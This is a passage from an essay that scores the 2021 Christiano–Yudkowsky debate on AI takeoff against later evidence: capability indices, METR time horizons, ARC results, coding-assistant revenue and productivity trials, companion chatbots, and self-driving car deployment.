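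On the narrow question of dates, the evidence from GPT-3 to GPT-4 supports Gwern and Yudkowsky. Even forecasters who worked directly with task scores, as Christiano recommended, predicted the MATH results would come years later than they did. But Yudkowsky's view of takeoff also required important abilities to appear without weaker versions that anyone could have noticed. Researchers who looked closely at small models usually found weaker versions, which is good evidence against sudden jumps in the underlying skill. It is less reassuring about warning time, because somebody has to be testing for the right skill before it becomes reliable.

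### Shallow patterns and a missing core

Yudkowsky also said in 2021 that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, learns shallow patterns that do not generalise far beyond the data. He doubted that making GPT-3 bigger would be enough to give it a "deep core" of intelligence. Christiano did not think such a core was missing. GPT-3 often seemed not to understand what was going on, but he expected this to fade as models grew, with ordinary adjustments and perhaps a different training loss. Yudkowsky expected it to fade too, but only after a large architectural innovation, meaning a new kind of internal structure for the network.

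They tried to turn this into a bet but couldn't agree on what counted as a large change. Christiano listed several possible changes, and Yudkowsky called some borderline and others big. Christiano said that by that standard, researchers were already making more than one big change a year. He also argued that even switching from a well-tuned older network to the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, helped only about as much as tripling the computing power. Yudkowsky doubted that figure. He pointed out that he was betting against any trick anybody might discover, including minor ones that happened to work unexpectedly well.

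GPT-4 did not settle the matter. OpenAI described it as a transformer trained to predict the next token and then adjusted with human feedback. That description sounds like Christiano's forecast, but OpenAI kept the details of the architecture secret. Christiano had said that a big break in the relation between model size and performance would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky. OpenAI's accurate forecasts show no such break within its own family of models.

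The test results are compatible with Yudkowsky's remark about shallow patterns. GPT-4 did best on exams whose subjects are covered extensively in textbooks and on websites. It solved 31 of 41 easy programming puzzles from the practice site LeetCode but only 3 of 45 hard ones, and it ranked below the 5th percentile in Codeforces programming contests. OpenAI checked for exam questions that were in the training data and reported the lower of the scores with and without them, so the good results were not just memorised answers. However, a model can still do well on a new question by following a familiar pattern.

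Gradient descent can find more than that. *Against LLM Reductionism* points to small transformers that learned a fully general method for modular addition, the kind used on a clock face. These networks were tiny and trained on one task, so they show what is possible but not what GPT-4 was doing. In other experiments, though, models trained on a particular kind of multi-step problem became almost perfect on examples like those in the training data but failed badly on more complex ones.

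*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) argues that a language model extrapolates from its training data in a direction set by the prompt. If the task is close to the data, the result looks like parroting. If the task is further away but the data still point towards the answer, the result looks like advanced reasoning. If the extrapolation is wrong, the model produces fluent nonsense. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's remark, but it shows that the remark is little use for prediction unless someone specifies what distance counts as "far".

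He never did, so it can't be scored exactly and fairly. It was a reasonable description of GPT-3 and still partly true of GPT-4. It has held up poorly as a claim about the limits of gradient descent, since the models that won Olympiad gold on unseen problems in 2025 also learned by gradient descent. Those models owed much of their improvement to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching good answers instead of for predicting text. This is closer to the change of loss that Christiano had allowed for than to a new architecture.

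## Reasoning models since late 2024 and the speed of passage through the human range

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models available to the public. A reasoning model works through a long chain of steps before it answers. To train one, developers give an ordinary language model problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks where the code must pass tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning then makes the chains that ended in a correct answer more likely and the others less likely, so nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy.

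Reasoning models also do better when they generate more reasoning before answering. Users can therefore get better answers by using more computing power on each question, without anyone training a larger model. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

### How new the idea was

Yudkowsky had expected progress to depend on discoveries that don't show up in investment figures beforehand, and o1 is a good candidate for one. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that recent gains had come largely without bigger training runs. Since the start of that year, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, had gone from about 10% to 25%. A forecaster who looked only at the size of training runs would have missed these gains. Bengio,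 Clare and Prunkl suspected that developers had yet to find other clever techniques.

Most of the methods were old, though. AlphaGo had combined reinforcement learning with search in 2016. Steinhardt attributed the largest share of the 2023 MATH record to training a model on its own correct solutions, a simple version of the same approach. So a slightly worse system did come first, as Christiano's argument requires, and people were already using it on the tasks they cared about.

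OpenAI's lead was also short. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025 and published the method. Epoch AI scores R1 at 139.7 on its Capabilities Index, below the full version of o1 at 142.7 but above o1-preview at 135.8, which OpenAI had released a little over four months earlier as its first public version. The technique did not allow AI to improve itself within weeks. If it had, four months would have been a long lead.

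Vanessa Kosoy's view that new ideas usually change the rate of progress fits these events better than either man's picture.

### Epoch's index

Epoch AI built its index because single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores stop telling them apart. The index joins many overlapping tests into one scale, so that it can compare models that never took the same test. Methods of this kind estimate an ability θ for each model and a difficulty *b* for each question. The chance of a correct answer is then

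1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit more ability gives it 73%, and two units give it 88%. Epoch sets its own units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI links this acceleration to reasoning models, although its estimated start is five months before o1's release. That gap may not matter much, because the method looks for a single breakpoint and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous. Since September 2024 the best score has risen almost linearly at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

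Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to AI models' scores on four measures up to a given date, checked each curve's predictions for the next six months, and repeated the test with later dates. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so the data don't determine the exact growth rate. The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

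Epoch's dated scores give an estimate of the size of the step. The full o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and the best model without reasoning, released six days earlier, scored 135.2. How much time this 7.5-point gap represents depends on which earlier rate of progress one uses.

| Earlier rate of progress | Points per year | Years of progress in o1's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's trend for models without reasoning | 6 | 1.3 |
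| GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, March 2022 to June 2024 | 5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, March 2023 to June 2024 | 3 | 2.5 |

The last rate is so low because the best score barely changed in the year after GPT-4. The scores have margins of error of a few points, but the bottom of o1's interval is still about four points above the top of the other interval.

A straight line on this index is weaker evidence for Christiano than it looks. Epoch set the scale using GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so nobody in 2021 could have extended the line. In the debate, Yudkowsky objected that progress looks gradual once you know what to graph. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten went further, arguing that someone can always find a measure, group or period afterwards that makes a straight line fit. The index's units are also debatable. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where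 the step from 115 to 130 may not be as big as the step from 85 to 100.

The trend has at least continued since Epoch fitted its line. The best score rose by about 15 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and at the same rate between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later. An arbitrary line fitted to past scores would not usually match later ones.

Newer figures point to a second acceleration, this time inside one company. METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, published on 5 November 2026, that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by the company's version of Epoch's index. Infobae's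 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

The estimate also includes models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't check this, and they see a company's progress later and in larger steps than its staff do.

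### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is easier to picture than Epoch's. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. It then estimated each model's time horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures.

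*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon therefore doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, every four months between o1 and GPT-5, and every three months after that. METR's estimates of the doubling time, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), are also shorter for later starting dates.

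| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

If the horizon had grown at a constant exponential rate, the starting date would make no difference. A correction METR made in March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which is only about a third of a doubling.

The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The horizons of GPT-4 and o1 are near the two ends of the easier range, so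 much of the rise between them may have needed only a modest gain in skill. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours was harder but took less time. If Fithian is right, underlying skill has probably accelerated more than the horizons have.

METR then ran out of sufficiently hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the most difficult ones, leaving little basis for an upper limit on its time horizon, and according to Lee the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. A real jump in early 2026 would have been hard to tell from noise. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

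*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented an update with new tasks. These were much longer and often more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks requiring judgement than on coding.

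The horizons also overstate what models do in ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of METR's original tasks, that none involve dealing with other agents, and that few punish mistakes. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that in October 2026 agents succeeded at 46% of the company's real research tasks lasting two to four hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon on such work should succeed at well over half. The estimate had been 23% in March, so although success rates were much lower than on METR's tests, they were still rising quickly.

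### The ARC puzzles

The most sudden-looking gains came on tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, scored 75.7%, a gain that would have taken more than 50 years at the earlier rate of five points in four years.

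o3's result is a large discontinuity by the method AI Impacts used on steamships and explosives, but a smaller one if every kind of program is counted. Specialised solvers in a public competition had improved from 33% to 55.5% during 2024 on a similar hidden set, so o3 was about a year ahead of them. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public examples, and o1-preview had already reached an intermediate score of about 20%. This is Kosoy's boundary problem again, since the same result represents fifty years of progress for general language models and one year for ARC solvers.

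ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, and the player must discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve every one. ARC Prize's own results give the best AI scores as follows:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

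The score rose from almost nothing to nearly two-thirds in under six months. Percentages make this rise look more abrupt because they compress differences near zero, where a model can improve a great deal before its score moves. Using the logarithm of the odds, as in the formula for ability above, removes much of this effect. On that scale, the score rose by about 1.1 a month from March to July and 1.0 a month from July to September. Three results are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of a sudden break.

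The score also depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The gap between these two scores is larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra, which came six weeks apart.

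### What a discontinuity would have looked like

By a modest definition, a discontinuity is a single release that makes ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Epoch's index had been rising by six points a year, so o1 would have needed to score about 195 in December 2024 to qualify. Eighteen months later, the best public model had reached 162. A model that answered every question correctly would have had no finite score, and Epoch could only have placed it above the hardest test. A discontinuity would have shown up as one model saturating nearly all the benchmarks at once, including those that earlier models could solve almost none of.

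On METR's measure, ten years of progress at the long-run doubling time of 196 days multiplies the time horizon by about 400,000. To make that jump from GPT-4's four minutes, the next model would have had to complete projects that take a person thirteen years of full-time work. Instead, o1 reached 40 minutes, 21 months after GPT-4. The same calculation isn't possible for ARC-AGI-3, because it had no earlier trend.

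None of the measures with earlier results to compare against showed anything on that scale, except ARC-AGI-1 when described most narrowly. This favours Christiano on the shape of progress so far. It counts only a little against Yudkowsky, who expected the decisive break at a level of ability that these models may not have reached. A forecaster who confidently extended the trends of early 2024 would have been wrong within a year, because the slope more than doubled.

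### Through the human range

Christiano also predicted in 2021 that on many tasks AI would move slowly through the human range, the span from a typical competent person to the best in the world. Yudkowsky had argued since 2008 that the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. If so, a quickly improving AI should cross that gap almost before anyone notices.

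The older evidence favours Christiano. AI Impacts (2020) found that chess programs took around 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. Go programs took more than 30 years to cover the same range, finishing in 2017 (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). In the video game StarCraft, programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). Image recognition was much quicker, taking three years to go from an untrained person's accuracy to a trained person's.

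Christiano's prediction starts from competent play, so measuring from beginner level would make these passages too long to test it. The dates below begin when programs were roughly as good as an ordinary serious competitor.

| Field | Ordinary competitor | Among the best or better | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1967: Mac Hack plays in tournaments at about club level | 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov | 30 |
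| Go | 2009: programs hold low dan ranks, the first grades above ordinary club level, on a public server | 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 7 |
| Competitive programming | 2022: DeepMind's AlphaCode ranks near the middle in simulated contests | 2025: an OpenAI system solves all 12 problems at the university world finals | 3½ |

At the programming finals, the best human team solved eleven problems. Two months earlier, a human programmer had beaten OpenAI's entry in a different kind of contest, a ten-hour optimisation problem. 2025 is therefore a reasonable but approximate date for the end of the passage through the human range.

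The starting date in programming is even less certain. AlphaCode got its result by writing a huge number of programs for each problem and filtering them. General language models, which made far fewer attempts, were still well behind. OpenAI placed GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at the 11th percentile of human contestants on Codeforces, a programming contest website. Four months later it placed o1 at the 89th percentile, and in December it reported that o3's rating was higher than those of more than 99% of contestants. By this measure, AI crossed most of the human range in seven months.

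Models improved about as fast on science questions. "GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark" reported in November 2023 that GPT-4 scored 39% on a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from other fields scored 34% with access to the internet, and people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject scored 65%. Within a year, o1 was outscoring the experts OpenAI had recruited for comparison. However, these results only show models moving from the level of a skilled non-expert to that of an ordinary expert, and nobody has measured the world's best scientist on such a test.

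A passage of one to four years through the human range counts against Christiano's prediction of "slowly" if that means anything like the pace of chess, though it is also far from overnight. In programming, several successive public models performed within the human range, and after each one users and rivals had months to see where things were heading. AI had already passed the human range in chess and Go before 2021, so they don't test Christiano's foresight. Progress in the fields that do test it has been faster than his wording suggests. But his broader theory allows for this, because it describes accelerating progress, and when the rate doubles, an AI crosses the same range in half the time.

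The fast cases may also be unrepresentative. As with BIG-bench, researchers tend to pick tasks just beyond the reach of current models. They also prefer tasks with answers a computer can check, and companies can then train models on similar problems by reinforcement learning. Naam describes this as a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The benchmarks that AI has passed would therefore show it crossing the human range quickly, even if it was moving slowly through most of what people do.

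METR's November update included tasks from outside that favoured group. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI may not yet have reached the bottom of Christiano's range on work like this, so the time it will take to cross that range is still unknown.

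## Coding assistants, companion chatbots and self-driving cars

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about both what AI would be able to do and what people would buy. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep most useful AI off the market. He said that if he had to bet on a product whose revenue would suddenly jump, he would pick one that governments mostly left alone, such as programming assistants or romantic chatbots, which he called "anime waifus". He gave self-driving cars as an example of a technology that might work years before anyone was allowed to sell it.

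### Codex and its revenue

OpenAI's Codex was a version of GPT-3 with extra training on computer code. In June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, began testing Copilot, which used Codex to suggest the next few lines as a programmer typed. Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. He doubted that the best earlier assistant on the market could have written an asteroid game, even in an equally rigged demonstration. Christiano agreed that Codex made a radically better demonstration but said it was still not useful.

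Christiano used Codex to explain what causes sudden jumps. He thought a model becomes more useful fairly smoothly with each doubling in size or year of research, so a jump depends on when somebody first turns it into a product. If nobody tries until the model is good enough to transform an industry, the product comes as a shock. If somebody tries earlier, the first version is weak and customers watch it improve. Christiano thought OpenAI had built Codex somewhat before it could be a big deal, so he expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming very significantly before the end.

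He also sketched a revenue curve in which sales would climb quickly to less than $10 million a year and then double annually. The table below starts the doubling from $10 million, the upper limit of that initial climb, in either 2021 or 2022.

| Year | Christiano's curve | Annual revenue of actual products |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $40–80 million | Copilot: at least $200 million (July) |
| 2025 | $80–160 million | Cursor: over $1 billion (November); Claude Code: $1 billion (November) |
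| 2026 | $160–320 million | Claude Code: over $2.5 billion (February) |

The Copilot figure is an inference. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in July 2024 that Copilot was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018, and press reports from 2018 put GitHub's revenue at $200 million or more. The other figures are run rates (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) from Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, and Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code. Companies choose when to announce such figures, and no outsider has audited these.

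Even so, the error is too large for accounting to explain. In February 2026 Claude Code alone was earning about eight times the most generous value on Christiano's curve, a level the curve would not reach until 2029. Taken literally, his forecast was for the revenue of OpenAI's Codex, which was withdrawn in March 2023 and whose name OpenAI reused for a new coding agent in 2025. But he offered the curve as an example of how AI products develop, and AI coding products developed much faster than he forecast.

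Yudkowsky had suggested a bet on this, in which Christiano would win if Codex's income followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it looked "jumpier". Stagnation would surprise neither man. They never agreed on how to measure jumpiness. Cursor's annualised revenue was $100 million in January 2025, $500 million in June and over $1 billion in November. Tenfold growth in ten months is extraordinary, but it was gradual enough that anyone checking every few months would have seen intermediate values.

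Christiano proposed a more precise standard for machine translation. He guessed that most of its growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, would come in years when revenue less than tripled. Coding assistants grew much faster than that. Copilot had 4.7 million paying subscribers in January 2026, which comes to at least $470 million a year at its lowest price. Cursor and Claude Code bring the total to about $2.5 billion, compared with perhaps $250 million for Copilot in mid-2024, so revenue grew roughly fivefold a year.

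Yudkowsky also said he might be talked into a bet, which he would have won, with Christiano taking his own curve and Yudkowsky taking "literally anything else". Christiano objected that they should bet on whether revenue would be above or below some figure, because he doubted that failure would surprise him more than it surprised Yudkowsky. On those terms Yudkowsky would have had to predict a number above the curve, and he had said only that neither stagnation nor a massive leap within two years should surprise him much. He deserves some credit for naming programming as a likely place for a jump in income.

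Revenue relative to cost has been closer to what Christiano expected. He said he would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it had cost, and he expected Codex's value to be modest compared with the spending behind it. Claude Code was growing very quickly and had reached a $2.5 billion revenue run rate, but Anthropic was spending on a still larger scale and announced that figure while raising $30 billion from investors.

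### How much faster do programmers work?

Revenue is a poor measure of usefulness, as Yudkowsky pointed out. When several companies compete, their customers keep much of the benefit, and prices may not rise as the product improves. Companies could also spend billions on assistants that barely speed up programming. If a programmer costs an employer $150,000 a year, a $200-a-month subscription pays for itself when it makes the programmer 1.6% more productive.

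Randomised trials give more direct evidence. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server and gave about half of them Copilot. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for the others. The task was short, standard and unconnected to any existing software, which suited an assistant trained on public code.

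*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), by Kevin Cui, Mert Demirer, Sonia Jaffe and colleagues, combined three field experiments on programmers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed large manufacturer. Among the 4,867 programmers, those given a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly have been anywhere from 6% to 46%. Less experienced programmers gained more.

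In a trial published in July 2025, METR found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their own open-source projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor with the Claude models of early 2025. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence.

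METR began a larger trial the following month, with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that AI had reduced task times by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. They also probably understated the time saved, because between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and these were presumably the tasks where it helped most. Many programmers by then valued the assistants enough to turn down paid work without them, which made the time saved hard to measure, and METR decided to redesign the experiment.

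Writing code faster also has drawbacks that a short trial may miss. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), by Hao He and colleagues, compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced much more code for a month or two, then slowed to roughly their earlier pace. Automatic checks found about 30% more warnings in their code, and its complexity rose by about 40%. The projects decided for themselves whether to adopt Cursor, so other changes in those projects could explain part of the difference.

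These studies fit Christiano's description of bad assistants followed by slightly better ones. Copilot completed lines of code in 2021, and four years later agents were changing whole projects, with many intermediate versions sold along the way. The trials up to early 2026 gave less support to his claim that assistants would speed up programming "very significantly". However, the tools improved quickly, so every published trial tested versions that were already old when its results appeared.

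### Romantic chatbots

In November 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that his "sheer impression" was that romantic chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before AI had "freedom-of-the-road". He said he would not be surprised if they already earned that much in China, and that he had not studied either industry. In September he had suggested that by 2031, if the world was still there, companions running on GPT-6 might be a hundred-billion-dollar industry and the cause of a growing moral panic.

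Christiano was willing to disagree about romantic chatbots but had not looked into them either. He guessed that the technology would change before social habits did, so the speed of adoption would depend partly on how quickly people accepted the chatbots.

Published revenue estimates for companion chatbots differ by a factor of more than 200. Appfigures, a company that tracks app stores, expected companion apps to take in about $120 million in 2025. Grand View Research, which sells market reports, put the "AI companion" market at $28 billion in 2024. The larger figure makes sense only if it includes many kinds of assistant other than AI girlfriends. The Appfigures estimate is much closer to what Yudkowsky was talking about, although it leaves out payments on websites, where many sexual chatbots operate.

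Company accounts also point to the lower range. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, runs Talkie and its domestic version Xingye, two of the most popular companion apps. In accounts filed before its stock-market listing in January 2026, it reported about $20 million in 2024 revenue from the two apps. It would have taken dozens of companies of that size to reach $1 billion, so Yudkowsky's suspicion about China in 2021 was almost certainly wrong for companion apps of this kind.

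General chatbots make the category harder to measure. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added a flirtatious cartoon companion named Ani to its chatbot Grok, almost exactly the product Yudkowsky had described. Users pay for Grok as a whole, so nobody outside xAI can say how much revenue Ani brings in. For ChatGPT, a rough upper estimate is possible. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, classified 1.9% of messages as concerning relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% as games and role play. Their combined share, 2.3%, of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion would be about $300 million, and most of those conversations were probably not romantic.

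On this evidence, romantic chatbots had not reached $1 billion by the end of 2025, although unreported website sales leave some doubt. The moral panic came when the apps were earning roughly a thousandth of the $100 billion that Yudkowsky had imagined. Parents sued Character.AI after their children's suicides, and in November 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companion services to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

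### Ten cities by July 2023

In early 2016, well before the debate, Christiano bet at even odds that people would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets, because everyone disagreed with him. In *Self-driving car bets* (2023) he explained how he had lost. He had given the event a 60% chance after only 10 to 20 hours of reading about the field. Almost everyone he asked thought 50% was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy.

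The dozen losses count as one forecasting error because every bet depended on the same event. Christiano later thought he should have given that event a 30 to 40% chance, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He also disagreed with the common claim that everyone had been wildly optimistic about self-driving cars. Most of the specialists he talked to had been sceptical, and investors can reasonably fund a technology that will probably fail.

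Only Phoenix clearly met the terms by the deadline. One reader listed eight cities where General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was running a service or seemed about to. Another, a Cruise customer in San Francisco, replied that he could use the service only from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and only in half of the city, and that a service with an exclusive waiting list was hardly public.

When a reader asked for a new forecast, Christiano gave a median of two and a half years, or January 2026, for self-driving rides in ten of the fifty largest American cities. On 24 February 2026 Waymo, a sister company of Google, began offering rides to the public in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. It was already operating in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. Orlando is too small to count, but Waymo's San Francisco service also covers San Jose, which makes ten. The median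 date in Christiano's second forecast was therefore about a month too early, although one could object that the new cities shouldn't count yet because Waymo at first admitted riders there by invitation.

The lesson he drew for AI in general was that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than academic benchmarks suggest. If a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, an ordinary owner who drives 13,500 miles a year would see one or two mistakes a year and might think the car drives well. A fleet of 2,500 taxis that each cover 50,000 miles a year would make 12,500. Most of the engineering goes into situations that are unlikely to come up in a test drive.

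Christiano warned against assuming that reliability would hold back every use of AI as much as it had held back self-driving cars. Driving requires many quick decisions that can't be undone, while software engineers can run tests and think again. A reader similarly expected AI to work as an increasingly capable assistant long before it could replace a person. The success of coding assistants over the next three years fits both predictions, since programmers could usually catch the tools' mistakes before they did harm.

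### What counts as self-driving

A reader of the debate quoted Yudkowsky as guessing "very tentatively" that AI would kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. The meaning of this guess depends on which level of automation he had in mind, on the scale from 0 to 5 that engineers use. At level 2, the car steers and brakes but a driver must keep watching. At level 4, it drives by itself within a limited area or in certain conditions, as Waymo's cars do. At level 5, it can drive anywhere a person could.

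If level 4 is enough, Yudkowsky's guess was already wrong when he made it, because Waymo had begun selling driverless rides to the public in suburban Phoenix in October 2020. The reader who quoted him assumed he meant level 5 and proposed a bet that humanity would survive for at least a month after the public could buy or hail a car able to drive itself from the East Coast to the West Coast.

In the September conversation, Yudkowsky imagined that the company that ends the world could also use the same technology to build a true self-driving car. In his scenario, everyone would die a few years before regulators would have approved the car. Christiano replied that self-driving cars would very likely be in wide use by then.

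| Forecast | What it needs | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2021: AI kills everyone before self-driving cars are commercialised | Depends on the meaning | False for level 4, open for level 5 |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: romantic chatbots earn $1 billion a year before AI has the freedom of the road | Cars free to drive anywhere | Neither had clearly happened by the end of 2025 |
| Christiano, 2016: rides in ten American cities by July 2023 | Level 4 service | About two and a half years late |
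| Christiano, 2021: wide use before AI can end the world | Level 4 or 5 on a large scale | Open |

Self-driving cars are still a long way from "wide use". Waymo gave about 15 million rides in 2025, three times as many as the year before, while Uber's drivers completed more than 11 billion trips in 2024. Yudkowsky had worried that self-driving technology might find some lightly regulated use worth $10 billion a year and so win the race against chatbots on a technicality. At around $20 a ride, Waymo's 2025 sales would have been about $300 million. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was giving 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025, about as many as Waymo had given each week that spring.

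*Even after GPT-4*, a sceptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the deployment of self-driving cars at roughly the level of five or even ten years earlier. This is wrong, since nobody could hail a driverless taxi in 2015 and only people in a few suburbs could in 2020. The essay also quotes Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work until 2022, calling the deployments "pretty minimal". That was fair in October 2025, when Waymo had about 2,500 cars in a country with more than 280 million vehicles.

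*Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* objects that even Waymo's cars are not fully autonomous. Waymo employs people to advise its cars remotely in situations the cars can't interpret, although the company says the car still does the driving. This matters little to passengers but more to forecasts of economic growth, because the labour saved depends on how many cars one remote worker can look after.

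### Permission or technology

The three products seem at first to support Yudkowsky's view that regulation is the main obstacle. Almost nothing in the law stopped programmers from installing coding assistants, which earned billions of dollars within five years. Self-driving cars needed government approval and earned far less, although companies had worked on them for longer.

Texas offers a better test because it removed most of the legal obstacles early. In 2017 it allowed driverless cars on its roads without a special permit and stopped its cities from making their own rules. If regulation had been the main obstacle, driverless taxis should have appeared there soon afterwards. But the public could not hail one until Cruise opened a small night-time service in Austin in late 2022, and Waymo did not offer rides in the city until March 2025. For at least five years, companies were allowed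 to run driverless taxis but lacked a good enough car, or at least one they could afford to run.

California's regulators did cause delays. They postponed a vote on letting Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, then approved the rides in August 2023. That October a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The state ended Cruise's service in California by suspending its permit, but only after the technology had failed in the kind of rare situation that Christiano thought engineers would need years to handle. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

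Delivery robots also weaken the case for blaming regulation, because their use grew slowly even though they generally face lighter rules than self-driving cars. Starship operates small robots that carry groceries along pavements at walking pace, where a mistake is much less dangerous. Figures that a reader collected under *Self-driving car bets* put its total deliveries at 500,000 in June 2020, 2 million in October 2021 and 4 million in April 2023. That is about 94,000 a month in the first period and 111,000 a month in the second.

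Companion chatbots also faced few special rules until 2025, but they earned much less than coding assistants. Light regulation may have been necessary for a sudden rise in revenue, but it wasn't enough. Customers also had to be willing to pay, and employers will pay more for a programmer's time than most people will for a simulated companion.

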